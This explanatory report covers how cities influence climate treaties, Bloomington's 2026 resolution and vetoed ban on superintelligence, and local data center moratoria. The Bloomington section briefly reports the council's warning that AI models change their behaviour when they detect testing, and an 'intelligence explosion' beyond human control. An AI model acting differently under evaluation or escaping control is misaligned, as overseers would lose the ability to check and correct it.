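ICLEI, which came out of the campaign for city bans on ozone-destroying chemicals, now has more than 2,500 local and regional governments as members. It advises them on planning, measuring emissions and finding money, and it coordinates their lobbying at the UN.

C40 is a smaller network of mostly large cities. It started in 2005 alongside a G8 summit, and its nearly 100 members now produce about a quarter of the world's economic output, according to *Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?* (Lot, Goyal and Hoppe, 2025). Members must write a climate plan that fits the Paris Agreement, adopt a target based on climate science and report their progress. C40 (2026) stresses that membership is earned through performance, not fees. Foundations such as Bloomberg Philanthropies provide much of its funding.

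The Global Covenant of Mayors was formed in 2016 from a European and an international initiative. A mayor who signs publicly promises to measure the city's emissions, set a target, write a plan and report on it. Global Covenant of Mayors (2025) counted 13,830 members, home to about one in seven of the world's people, in 148 countries. Only 1,830 of the members were in Eastern Europe, most of Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Oceania combined.

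The covenant's staff estimated in the same report that members could be cutting emissions by 4.5 billion metric tons a year by 2050. In a press release the following June, Global Covenant of Mayors (2026) said its members were "projected" to make cuts of that size. Both statements are estimates that assume cities keep their promises.

The networks also work across political divides, up to a point. C40 has run a green building program in Beijing, Shanghai and two other Chinese cities. But Klaus noticed that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, disagreements between national governments began to affect the joint statements city networks were negotiating. He expected fewer declarations as a result, and possibly more practical projects between cities in rival countries.

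### How local governments take part

At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments named local authorities as one of nine groups they wanted to involve in sustainable development. At the climate talks, city networks form a recognized observer body called the Local Governments and Municipal Authorities (LGMA) constituency. The constituency describes itself as the official channel for cities and regions in *About the Local Governments and Municipal Authorities Constituency*. It was one of the first three such bodies, along with those for business and environmental groups. By 2011 it had 14 member organizations, according to *Intervention of the Local Governments and Municipal Authorities (LGMA) Constituency*, a speech to a UN workshop by David Cadman. Cadman, a Canadian councillor, was then president of ICLEI, which coordinates the constituency.

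As observers, local governments can make short statements and submit written proposals, but they cannot vote. National governments rarely vote either, because the parties to the UNFCCC never agreed on voting rules and so make decisions by consensus. In practice, observers lack the power to object, which a party such as Saudi Arabia can use to hold up a paragraph it dislikes.

Local governments have long argued that they should not have the same status as interest groups. In Cancún in 2010, national governments partly agreed, adopting a decision that listed local authorities as a kind of government rather than as part of civil society. This is the earliest such reference listed in the COP30 Presidency's *One-Stop-Shop for Multilevel and Urban in the UNFCCC Process*, which took its list from the LGMA's own position paper. The decision did not give cities any new rights in the negotiations.

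### References to cities in the Paris Agreement

In 2007 the networks began a joint campaign for the next climate agreement to recognize local governments, involve them in national climate planning and help them get international money for their projects.

On 4 December 2015, during the first week of the Paris conference, Mayor Anne Hidalgo and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, hosted hundreds of local leaders at Paris city hall. The mayors declared their support for long-term goals "such as" running entirely on renewable energy or cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050. They also promised to reduce urban emissions by "up to" 3.7 billion metric tons a year by 2030. Under this wording, a city could do very little and still keep its promise.

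National governments adopted the Paris Agreement eight days later. The agreement itself does not mention cities, but in its preamble governments recognized "the importance of the engagements of all levels of government and various actors", in accordance with each country's own laws. Article 7 describes adaptation to climate change as a challenge with local and subnational dimensions, among others. Under Article 11, programs that build countries' capacity to deal with climate change should foster a sense of ownership at the national, subnational and local levels.

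In the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to promote cooperation to mobilize more ambitious climate action by many groups, including "cities and other subnational authorities" (UNFCCC, 2015). They also welcomed what these groups were already doing and invited them to do more and to record their actions on a public website.

None of this obliges cities to do anything, or national governments to do anything for them. Lawyers use a preamble to interpret a treaty, but it creates no duties of its own, and the reference to national laws lets each country decide how much power its local governments have. The sentence in Article 7 is only a description, and Article 11 uses "should" rather than the binding "shall". Language that welcomes or invites is even weaker. The agreement does require each country to prepare and maintain a national pledge, but a government can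 write one without consulting its cities.

The Paris Agreement does not connect local governments with national pledges. ICLEI Oceania's *Local Governments and Municipal Authorities Constituency (LGMA)* therefore overstates the case when it calls Paris a turning point that recognized local governments' essential role in strengthening those pledges.

The networks probably did influence the phrases about local government. They had asked for recognition years earlier, had access to the delegates, and got the recognition they asked for. The meeting at city hall cannot have been the main reason, since governments had used similar language in Cancún five years before. Granting recognition also required little of governments.

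Cities had much less influence on the parts of the agreement that governments fought over. The United States and China had announced their targets together in November 2014, which made an agreement based on national pledges look achievable. Small island states and other vulnerable countries pushed for the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and they could refuse to join a consensus that left it out.

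Later conferences added similar references. In Glasgow in 2021, governments noted the urgent need for action at several levels of government, and in Dubai in 2023 they urged such action. More than 70 governments also made a voluntary promise in Dubai to work with their local authorities on the next round of national pledges. This promise may help cities more than another mention in a preamble, because it could bring them into discussions while their own government is deciding what to offer.

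### Did the members cut emissions?

Cities could also influence climate agreements by example. If they cut emissions cheaply, national governments might feel able to promise more. This depends on whether cities in these networks have made cuts they would not have made otherwise.

The networks' own figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. C40 and the Global Covenant of Mayors reported that C40 cities' emissions per person fell by 7.5 percent between 2015 and 2024, according to ESG Dive. A cut of that size would not lower total emissions in a city whose population grew by more than about 8 percent in that period. The figure also lacks a comparison with cities outside C40, many of which were getting cleaner electricity from the same national grids.

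Checking pledges against results has a similar weakness. Hsu, Tan and colleagues found in 2020 that about 60 percent of the cities they examined in the European covenant were on track to meet their 2020 targets. But the cities had reported their own emissions, and later research suggests that C40 cities may systematically underreport theirs.

The effect of climate networks is hard to measure because the cities that join tend to be those already willing to act. Lucchitta et al. (2024) cite earlier research in which a city's size, income and membership of climate networks all helped to explain whether it had a climate plan. A large, rich city with a green mayor would probably cut emissions whether or not it joined C40, so simply comparing members with other cities would attribute some of the mayor's effect to the network.

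Lot and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They followed 795 cities in OECD countries, most of them wealthy, from 2002 to 2018. Forty-three were C40 members, and 40 of those joined during the study. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a city's emissions after it joined with the change over the same years in cities that had not joined. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups. They also adjusted for population, income, weather and each city's existing trend.

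The study found no statistically significant effect of C40 membership on carbon dioxide emissions. In the main estimate, joining C40 was associated with an increase of 0.57 million metric tons a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a cut of 0.83 million to an increase of 1.98 million. Two newer versions of the method gave an increase of 1.06 million and a cut of 0.17 million, neither of them significant. Even the most favorable end of the three intervals is a cut of 1.3 million tons, or about 4 percent of the 32.7 million that C40 members emitted a year on average. The study could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

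One of the newer methods also showed members' emissions dipping by about 2.15 million metric tons in the year before they joined C40. The cities may have made cuts to qualify, in which case C40 deserves some credit, or C40 may have admitted cities that were already improving. The researchers could not tell which, and the other newer method showed no clear difference in trends before joining.

The emissions data may also be too coarse to detect modest changes within a city. To avoid relying on self-reported figures, the researchers used a global map of fossil fuel emissions built from national fuel statistics, the locations of power plants and satellite images of lights at night. A city that insulated its apartment buildings would look much the same in those images. Lot and colleagues point out that the map agrees well with cities' own inventories, but it could do that by distinguishing big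 emitters from small ones and still miss such changes. The data also stop in 2018, too early to show much effect from the plans that C40 members wrote after Paris.

The same researchers studied two members, Copenhagen and Bogotá, using documents and at least two interviews for each. In both, C40 had helped to raise or maintain the city's ambitions but had done little to get the plans carried out. Copenhagen's departments already worked well together before it joined, and its targets depended partly on national decisions about congestion charges and energy taxes that were never made. Bogotá got useful money and staff from the network, but it had not carried out any of the plans the researchers examined, and its emissions had risen. The researchers also write that the publicity C40 gave Copenhagen helped to drive a reform of Danish law, which would be the kind of national influence that matters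 here, but they do not identify the law.

*Do municipal efforts 'move the needle' in reducing local greenhouse gas emissions?* reports a more favorable result. It also used difference-in-differences, but it tested particular steps taken by American cities instead of network membership. Cities that had completed an inventory of their community's emissions significantly reduced emissions from fuel burned in homes between 2010 and 2015. An inventory is one of the first things the networks ask of a new member, so their advice may be sound. However, a newly elected council that cares about the climate might order an inventory and a home insulation program in the same year, and the method cannot fully separate their effects.

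Even a proven cut in a city's emissions would not necessarily strengthen the national pledge, because those emissions are already part of the country's total. If the city does more than the national government expected, the government can promise more next time, or it can let other places do less and still meet its current pledge. None of these studies examined which happens.

### American cities and states after the withdrawals

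President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Within days, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed the U.S. Climate Alliance, and more than a thousand mayors, governors, companies and universities signed a declaration called We Are Still In. Hundreds of cities joined Climate Mayors, a network that three mayors had started in 2014. They promised to keep working toward the American pledge under the agreement.

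The first withdrawal was a fairly gentle test. The agreement's rules prevented the United States from leaving until November 2020, and its diplomats kept taking part in the negotiations until then. President Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, so the country was outside for less than four months. No other country left in those years. The coalitions may have reassured foreign governments that American policy would change back, but those governments had their own reasons to stay and could also use American opinion polls to judge whether the policy might change.

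The second withdrawal has gone much further. *Paris Agreement* (United Nations, 2025), the UN's notice to other governments, states that the United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 and left a year later. By then Trump had announced that he would also take the country out of the UNFCCC. The formal notice is dated 27 February 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so it takes effect on 27 February 2027. As of December 2026, the United States is out of the Paris Agreement but still legally a party to the UNFCCC, though it has stopped sending delegations to the talks. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, no other country has ever announced that it wants to leave the UNFCCC.

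Leaving both treaties makes it harder for the United States to return. Only parties to the UNFCCC can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the UNFCCC first. The Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether the president could rely on that vote or would need a new two-thirds vote. If a new vote is necessary, just over a third of senators could keep the country out, regardless of how many mayors want to return.

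The unofficial American delegation to COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, had more than 120 state, local and business leaders. Naharnet's *Democrats attend UN climate talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists city mayors, 18 Democratic members of Congress and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, among them. The members of Congress had attended 60 to 70 meetings. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reported that American politicians were promising to return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". All of them attended as observers and had no seat in the negotiations.

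Cities and states have continued their own climate policies. The most developed example of cooperation with a foreign government is California's emission permit market, which has been linked with Quebec's since 2014, so companies in either place can use permits from the other. The Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the arrangement was in effect a treaty, which the Constitution forbids states to make. A federal judge rejected the argument the next year. Spain's environment minister said in Antalya that her government was working on climate agreements with California and the state of Washington. Cities have fewer policy options because states regulate most electricity companies.

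Jean Lemire, Quebec's climate envoy, told the Associated Press that some state and local governments had held back before the midterm elections because they feared retaliation from Washington. He expected more of them to act after the elections.

The coalitions could not replace the national pledge. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) describes a UN report from October that identified the abandoned American pledge as a reason to expect more warming. The report estimated that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century if the other countries kept their pledges, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier. It also named the United States as the major exception to a slowdown in emissions among the G20 economies in 2025. Two of the causes were a cold winter and the demand for electricity from new data centers, and local climate plans were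 not enough to offset them.

Kate Wright, the director of Climate Mayors, has said that the United States could still cut emissions by 54 to 62 percent by 2035 with strong state and local leadership. Her organization has a stake in this projection, and the 2025 figures do not yet support it.

City governments have not replaced the federal money. Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that the administration has cut support for climate research and stopped helping vulnerable countries cope with warming. After the first withdrawal, Bloomberg's foundation gave $4.5 million to cover the American share of the UN climate secretariat's budget, but federal aid to poorer countries had been in the billions of dollars.

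The third loss was bargaining power. Ilana Seid, Palau's ambassador to the UN and chair of the Alliance of Small Island States, said that American negotiators had been "incredibly persuasive" because of their country's size and power. She thought no large country was now trying to move the others in the same way. A governor can tell delegates that many Americans care about the climate, but cannot offer to cut American emissions further if China does the same, which is how the 2014 announcement came about.

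### A fossil fuel treaty that cities endorsed first

The Paris Agreement does not mention coal, oil or gas. Campaigners for a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty want governments to agree to stop expanding production of these fuels, wind down existing production, and help workers and poorer countries through the change. The name comes from the treaty on nuclear weapons. Vancouver became the first city to endorse the proposal in October 2020. The Pacific island nation of Vanuatu became the first state to do so in September 2022.

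Well over 100 cities and regional governments have endorsed the proposed fossil fuel treaty. By April 2026, 18 states were discussing such a treaty, including many small islands and larger countries such as Colombia and Pakistan. Their ministers met that month in Santa Marta, a Colombian coal port, and called for formal recognition that governments need to negotiate one, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Coalition of countries call for Santa Marta Conference to recognise need* (2026).

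They had gone there for a bigger meeting, the First Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels, which Colombia and the Netherlands hosted from 24 to 29 April. The campaign's founder, Tzeporah Berman, told Newsday (2026) that in 30 years of climate negotiations, countries had never gathered to discuss how to phase out fossil fuels. The hosts invited only governments they thought were willing, much as Canada had done for landmines. The 57 that came account for about a third of the world's fossil fuel consumption and a fifth of its production, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *High-level Segment of the First Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026).

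Local governments had better access in Santa Marta than they usually get at UN talks. Their representatives sat beside ministers in the small discussion groups and spoke between governments in the main hall, where observers normally have to wait until the end. Their main message was that national governments should work "with, not around" them. One participant suggested a registry of fossil-free zones, similar to the old lists of nuclear-free zones.

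Governments disagreed about the treaty. Panama, Malawi and Ghana called for a treaty for the first time. Others replied that it would take too long to negotiate, would undermine the Paris Agreement, or would drive away the countries that produce the fuels. The conference set up a scientific panel and three working groups, on national plans, finance and trade, and agreed to meet again in Tuvalu in 2027, but it did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *Co-host Takeaways on the First Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026) described the participants as ready to put existing commitments into action.

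The campaign was more positive about the hosts' full report, which came out in June. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Santa Marta Conference* (2026) says that 80 percent of the sectors involved had asked for an international mechanism to manage the phase-out. The sectors were groups such as trade unions, academics and Indigenous peoples, so the figure shows broad support among the people who wanted to be there, but not how many governments would sign. Formal negotiations have not begun.

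Cities endorsed the treaty before states did, but there is little reason to think they persuaded states to do so. Vancouver endorsed it, but Canada's government has not, and in Santa Marta Canada spoke about its commitments under the Paris Agreement. Vanuatu had been asking for stronger climate action for decades because rising seas and cyclones threaten it, and did not need cities to prompt it. The ICAN Cities Appeal on nuclear weapons is similarly weak evidence that cities influence states, since many of the cities that endorse it are in countries whose governments oppose the nuclear ban treaty.

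The early endorsements may also have made the campaign more credible. A new campaign with no governments behind it can look unrealistic, but this one could show journalists, donors and eventually ministers a list of well-known cities. It is unclear whether the list influenced Vanuatu or Colombia. None of the officials who made those countries' decisions is known to have named a city as the reason.

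## Bloomington's votes on superintelligence

Vancouver endorsed a fossil fuel treaty almost two years before any country did. Bloomington, Indiana, a university town of about 80,000 people, has taken a similarly early position on AI. In June 2026 its council asked the federal government to work on international agreements restricting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI that would match and then surpass human abilities in all domains. In November the council voted to ban superintelligence within the city limits, but the mayor vetoed the ban.

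### The resolutions of 2023 and 2026

Councilmember Dave Rollo first tried to pass a resolution in 2023. The draft he put before the Bloomington Common Council (2023) called on officials at every level of government to learn about the dangers of AI. Its main requests, quoted in a council candidate's blog post supporting it, *Bipartisanship* (2023), were that federal representatives impose a moratorium on developing AGI until someone could guarantee its "alignment with human values and well-being", and that they work on international agreements.

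Several people at Indiana University emailed the council to oppose the draft. According to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*, a local news report, Councilmember Steve Volan doubted that the resolution would move the state to act, especially with the state's flagship university against it. Susan Sandberg supported Rollo, but he withdrew the resolution when it became clear he probably lacked a majority.

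Rollo succeeded three years later, when the Bloomington Common Council adopted Resolution 2026-10 by nine votes to none on 10 June 2026. The roll calls in the council's record of its June 2026 meeting show that Volan, Sandberg and the council's 2023 president had all left by then. Rollo had also contacted the university's Luddy School, where researchers were working on AI safety. He told his colleagues that experts feared an "intelligence explosion", in which a model keeps improving itself until nobody can control it, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026).

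Much of the evidence in the preamble to Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was newer than the 2023 draft. The council cited a 2025 letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. It also noted that on 5 June, five days before the vote, Anthropic had called for a global pause in developing the most powerful systems. National campaigners and AI companies had clearly influenced Bloomington. That makes it harder to show that Bloomington influenced Washington, because anyone in Washington who later took up the idea could have got it from the same sources.

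The council urged elected officials to understand the technology and asked other local governments to join Bloomington in raising awareness and developing "shared democratic safeguards". It asked federal representatives to find out how serious the threat was and whether people could control an AI much more intelligent than themselves. It also asked them for a moratorium on AGI development unless someone could guarantee that AGI posed no extinction risk, and urged them to work on international agreements so that other countries would share and follow "any such regulations".

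This last request comes closest to a treaty, but the council did not suggest which countries should negotiate, how they would check on each other, or how anyone would recognize AGI. It is also unclear whether the United States should stop before other countries agree to. Read literally, the text is a request for an American moratorium and then for agreements to extend it abroad. An opponent could object that foreign companies would keep working in the meantime. The nuclear freeze campaign avoided this problem by asking both superpowers to stop together.

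The council told its clerk to send copies to the president, Indiana's members of Congress, the governor and the state legislature. Indiana's two senators would vote on any treaty that went to the Senate. But the list did not include the other local governments that the council hoped to recruit.

The members also risked very little by voting unanimously. At the same meeting, they split five to four over closing part of Kirkwood Avenue to cars for more than seven months a year, an issue where local businesses and drivers had something to lose.

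Unusually, Mayor Kerry Thomson appears to have signed the AI resolution. The published copy has a handwritten date on the line for her approval. In 2024, she had told the council that she would not sign resolutions on issues outside city business. The Indiana Daily Student (2024) reported that she blocked two resolutions by leaving them unsigned, first one about a pipeline and then one calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. The council overrode her both times.

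### What the ordinance would ban

Rollo then proposed Ordinance 2026-29, which would prohibit anyone from distributing or deploying artificial superintelligence in Bloomington. On 4 November all seven members present voted for it. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) reported that Rollo had consulted industry experts on the provisions and intended the ban as a temporary measure in the absence of state and federal law. The city could impose civil penalties or refer a case to the county prosecutor.

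The ordinance's definition of superintelligence covers only technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously, according to *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026). The ordinance therefore does not ban the AI that people in Bloomington use now. Rollo told the council that no superintelligent system existed yet but that the leading companies were trying to build one. Before the final vote, the council adopted several amendments, partly to narrow the ordinance's scope and reassure ordinary users.

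Some further details come from a poor source, a report for Chinese readers published on 17 November by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Sputnik said that Bloomington had banned AI in any form. It also described the seven votes as the whole council, which has nine members, and said the ordinance would become law without the mayor's signature, though in Indiana an unsigned ordinance does not become law. Sputnik put the fine at $2,500 for each day of violation, which is plausible because Indiana law caps a city's fine for a first violation of most ordinances at that amount.

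Sputnik also reported that repeal would require both a scientific consensus that the technology was 99.9999 percent safe and the consent of 95 percent of residents. These numbers look like an attempt to make exact the "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public support" that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 letter had asked for. If Sputnik's report is accurate, the ban would hardly be temporary, since 95 percent of a city's residents almost never agree on anything. But the conditions would not be very secure, because a later council can generally repeal an ordinance by an ordinary majority, whatever an earlier council wrote into it.

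### Models reached over the internet

A superintelligent model would almost certainly run in a data center elsewhere, and people in Bloomington would use it online. The council seems to have anticipated this, and a company could not escape the ban just by keeping its computers in another state. The ban as voted includes access through browsers and apps, according to Smith (2026), in *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It*, a critical article on the conservative site RedState. Sputnik reported that people outside Bloomington could also violate the ordinance if they helped an AI agent operate on local networks.

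A model might instead fall outside the ban because of how superintelligence is defined. WBIW describes superintelligence as superior "across all human domains". By that standard, a model that far surpassed every human mathematician and programmer but was mediocre at running a business would be legal. Rollo's own description, "virtually all cognitive fields", leaves more room to argue about whether such a model would count.

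The requirement that the system improve itself creates another gap. A developer could let a model redesign itself in the lab and then offer the public a copy that no longer changes. The copy would be just as capable, but the developer could say it was not covered because it did not improve itself. Rollo also described superintelligence as improving without continuous human supervision, so a company might avoid the label by having engineers approve each new version.

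Somebody would have to settle these arguments, and Bloomington has no laboratory for testing AI models. Even expert tests might not be enough, since the council warned in its resolution that models change their behavior when they detect that they are being tested. In practice, the city would probably have to ask developers whether their products were superintelligent. Such declarations had already failed Oakland in its dealings with nuclear weapons contractors.

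### Hoping that other cities follow

The ban alone could not protect Bloomington. Rollo calls superintelligence "a deadly risk for everyone", and if he is right, a system deployed in Chicago would endanger Bloomington just as much. The ordinance also leaves companies free to develop superintelligence, which is what the June resolution was meant to stop.

Rollo answers that other cities should copy the ordinance, and has said that similar laws in some 350 cities would burden developers enough to force wider action. The fines alone would not be enough. If 350 cities each charged a developer $2,500 every day, the total would be about $320 million a year, which the largest AI companies could afford. Blocking users city by city, or defending lawsuits in many places at once, would burden them more.

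A burden of this kind can influence national policy. One campaigner says that city bans on CFCs led manufacturers to offer to accept national regulation if Congress pre-empted local rules. AI developers might seek the same deal. This could produce a strong federal law, which would make it easier for the United States to negotiate a treaty, or a weak one that pre-empted Bloomington's ordinance and all the ordinances copied from it.

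But city CFC bans applied to products that companies were already selling. A ban on superintelligence places almost no burden on developers until one of them builds a system that fits the definition. By then it could be too late to start negotiating, if such a system improves as fast as Rollo thinks it might. The 350 laws would therefore have to influence Congress mainly as a sign of public opinion in the years before anyone could enforce them, and resolutions might do that nearly as well.

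An ordinance does attract more attention. Indiana Public Media reported that people mocked it, a conservative national site attacked it, and the Russian agency Sputnik reported it in Chinese. Even the mayor credited it with advancing a national conversation. But this kind of attention is hard to turn into diplomatic influence. China would have to be part of any serious agreement on frontier AI, and Sputnik told its Chinese readers that an American town had outlawed AI altogether.

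### The mayor's veto

Thomson announced on 19 November that she would not sign the ordinance as written. She objected that a law has to do more than state a principle, because her staff would have to enforce it. In her statement, printed in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she accepted that the risks of increasingly autonomous AI "deserve serious consideration", and she did not repeat her earlier objection that the subject was outside city business.

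She doubted that the city had the authority to regulate the technology and asked how it would identify violations and what enforcement would require. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had an easier job regulating nerve agents because it knew which company was testing them and where. Bloomington would be regulating a product that does not exist yet and would probably be sold by a company with no office in the city.

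The mayor found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling". Three weeks before the vote on superintelligence, the council had banned automated license plate readers and certain surveillance cameras, after at least 29 people spoke at the meeting. Askins reported that members had disagreed over whether to allow access to recordings for criminal investigations, because some thought this would weaken the ban (*Bloomington council votes 7–0 to ban license plate readers*, 2026). After that dispute, the city was unlikely to welcome inspections of residents' browsers. Pursuing only the companies that offered the technology would raise fewer privacy problems, but the city would still need a way to find out what they were offering.

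Thomson also worried about the local economy. Bloomington wants high-skill jobs, and she said it should avoid "unnecessary barriers" that might discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing there. Rollo had tried to answer this concern the night before, when he told the council that the technology the ordinance would ban was "emphatically not what tech businesses are using here or at IU" and praised the university for keeping people in charge of its systems. Askins (2026) pointed out in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* that investors might care less about Rollo's intentions than about how the city could apply a law whose technical limits nobody had yet established.

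If Thomson was right about investors, the ordinance might have deterred a small company in Bloomington even before superintelligence existed. But the leading developers do not depend on the city, so they would probably have carried on as before.

Overriding the veto would take six of the council's nine votes, and the first opportunity was the regular meeting on 2 December. The seven members who had passed the ordinance could override the veto without the two who had been absent, but members sometimes change their votes. In July, the council fell two votes short of overriding Thomson's veto of the Kirkwood Avenue closure after Rollo changed sides, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure*.

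As of 5 December, it is not clear whether the council tried to override the veto of the superintelligence ban. Without an override, the ordinance is defeated and Rollo will have to introduce a new one. After the veto, he said he was still optimistic about working with the mayor on a version she might sign, and she said she looked forward to continuing that work.

The veto does not affect the June resolution, which remains the council's official request for international agreements. That request would count as influence only if an Indiana senator or a federal official had acted on it, and the best evidence would be a reply or memo that mentioned Bloomington. In September, three months after the resolution, American lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence, but the Future of Life Institute had by then been asking for a prohibition for a year.

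### Rules for a city's own AI

Most local rules on AI are more modest and govern how city employees use it. Berkeley, for example, has a 2026 framework for the city's own use of AI. A Texas city's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Summary* (2025) separates ordinary tools that help with non-critical tasks from "heightened-scrutiny" AI, which makes significant decisions such as whether to approve someone's housing or benefits. Heightened-scrutiny tools need extra review and approval. The head of the IT department, supervised by the council and the city administrator, checks that tools are safe and trains the staff.

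These policies avoid most of Thomson's objections. A city has clear authority over its own employees and contracts, and it can inspect its own computers without spying on anyone. The Texas policy also covers people who buy AI tools for the city, so a company that wants the city's business may have to answer questions about its product. But these rules guard against a faulty program wrongly denying a resident benefits, which a city can prevent without help from foreign governments.

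## Local limits on AI data centers

Data centers are much easier for a city to regulate than superintelligence because they already exist and need building permits. Companies train and run frontier AI on huge numbers of specialized chips in these buildings, which need land, electricity and usually water for cooling. The largest use as much power as a big city. Meta expects its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to reach 5 gigawatts and cost more than $50 billion, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*. By comparison, Seattle uses about 1.1 gigawatts on average.

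Local governments usually control zoning and building permits, so a city can refuse a site within its borders, but it usually has no power over a site in the next county. Many local governments also run the water supply or offer tax breaks. They have less say over electricity, which in most of the country comes from state-regulated companies, though Seattle owns its utility. According to an opinion piece against moratoria in the Washington Examiner, data centers must also comply with federal laws on clean air, environmental review and endangered species, and at least 18 states have created special electricity rates for large users.

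### Counting the moratoria

By 7 October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban on data centers, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). That is a little over 1 percent of the roughly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships in the United States.

Other counts are much lower. In June, The Seattle Times' *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash* (2026) put the number at more than 70 cities and counties. The same month, Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026) reported more than 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, mostly from 2026 and concentrated in the Midwest and South. In August, the National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least tried a moratorium, though its list was not exhaustive, according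 to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The counts probably differ because some groups searched harder and some included pauses that had already expired, so the rise from 70 to 500 exaggerates how fast the movement grew that summer.

In California alone, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and late October, according to *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026). Nearly all local halts are temporary. The National League of Cities found only three permanent bans, in Marshall County, Indiana; St. Charles, Missouri; and Monterey Park, California.

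### Seattle's one-year moratorium

In April 2026 Seattle residents learned that four companies had approached the city's utility about building five large data centers. Together they would have needed up to 369 megawatts, about a third of what the city uses on an average day, according to CoStar's *Amazon's hometown could become biggest city to ban data center development*. KIRO 7's *Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* (2026) reported that supporters of a moratorium sent the council more than 37,000 letters in about 30 hours. That pace suggests a form letter, but council members could hardly ignore so many.

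The Seattle City Council voted 9 to 0 for a moratorium on large data centers on 9 June, and the mayor signed it two days later, according to the city's record of *Ordinance 127447* (2026). For one year, the city will not accept or approve applications for data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of 16,000 homes. The council can extend the moratorium by six months. It also told city departments to study how large data centers affect the grid, water use, electricity rates, jobs and public health.

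The council's reasons were mostly local. In Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*, the bill's main sponsor, Eddie Lin, blamed large AI data centers for higher utility bills, pollution and noise. He wanted to keep smaller facilities because they process data for hospitals, universities and 911 call centers. Another member, Debora Juarez, said in the same press release that the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers". But a critical op-ed, The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), quotes her as saying, "This is Seattle's position on AI and data centers", and reports that she would halt both entirely if she could. So at least one vote was partly about AI itself, but the ordinance sets its limit by electrical capacity and applies whether or not a building runs AI.

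Two projects are exempt from the moratorium because their developers applied before it began. One is a six-story building downtown, where Digital Realty plans to rent out server space, and the other is a nine-story building in the SODO district. Together they would add nearly 100 megawatts to the city's peak demand, according to *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026), an article on a local site that supports the campaign. Activists are now asking the city to require more environmental review of the downtown project.

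At a July hearing in Seattle, most speakers opposed new AI data centers, and the city was considering whether to extend its moratorium, adopt permanent rules or ban the centers completely, according to KIRO 7's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026).

### The veto in Minneapolis

Minneapolis had a shorter and looser moratorium. It lasted six months, until 21 November 2026, and exempted downtown projects under 350,000 square feet. The council wanted permanent rules before the moratorium expired, but members disagreed about how strict the rules should be.

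MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on data center regulations* (2026) describes three proposals. City staff proposed allowing new data centers only downtown, with at most 175,000 square feet of server space. The planning commission wanted a cap of 50,000 square feet and a council vote on every project. A council committee chose a cap of 150,000 square feet. Its version would require data centers to share existing downtown buildings with other uses, and those with more than 50,000 square feet of servers to join a renewable energy program.

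Elizabeth Shaffer, one of the rules' main authors, argued that a few small data centers in empty office buildings would bring in tax revenue and create construction jobs. Labor organizations wanted looser limits. But MPR News analyzed about 1,600 written public comments and found that the vast majority opposed data centers and almost half called for a ban.

On 12 November the members who wanted a ban won their second choice, an amendment requiring the council to approve each new data center. The ordinance then passed by seven votes to six. Aurin Chowdhury said in MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026) that voting on each data center would let the council consider how a company planned to use it, such as for AI surveillance. The approval requirement was the closest Minneapolis came to regulating AI through its zoning code.

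Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance a week later. He said he would sign the staff's version, but that case-by-case votes would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and amount to a "de facto ban". On 20 November, the council failed to get the nine votes it needed to override him. *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails* (McBride, 2026) reports that the moratorium ended with no new rules in place. The council plans to vote again on 17 December, after a public hearing (MPR News, *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month*, 2026).

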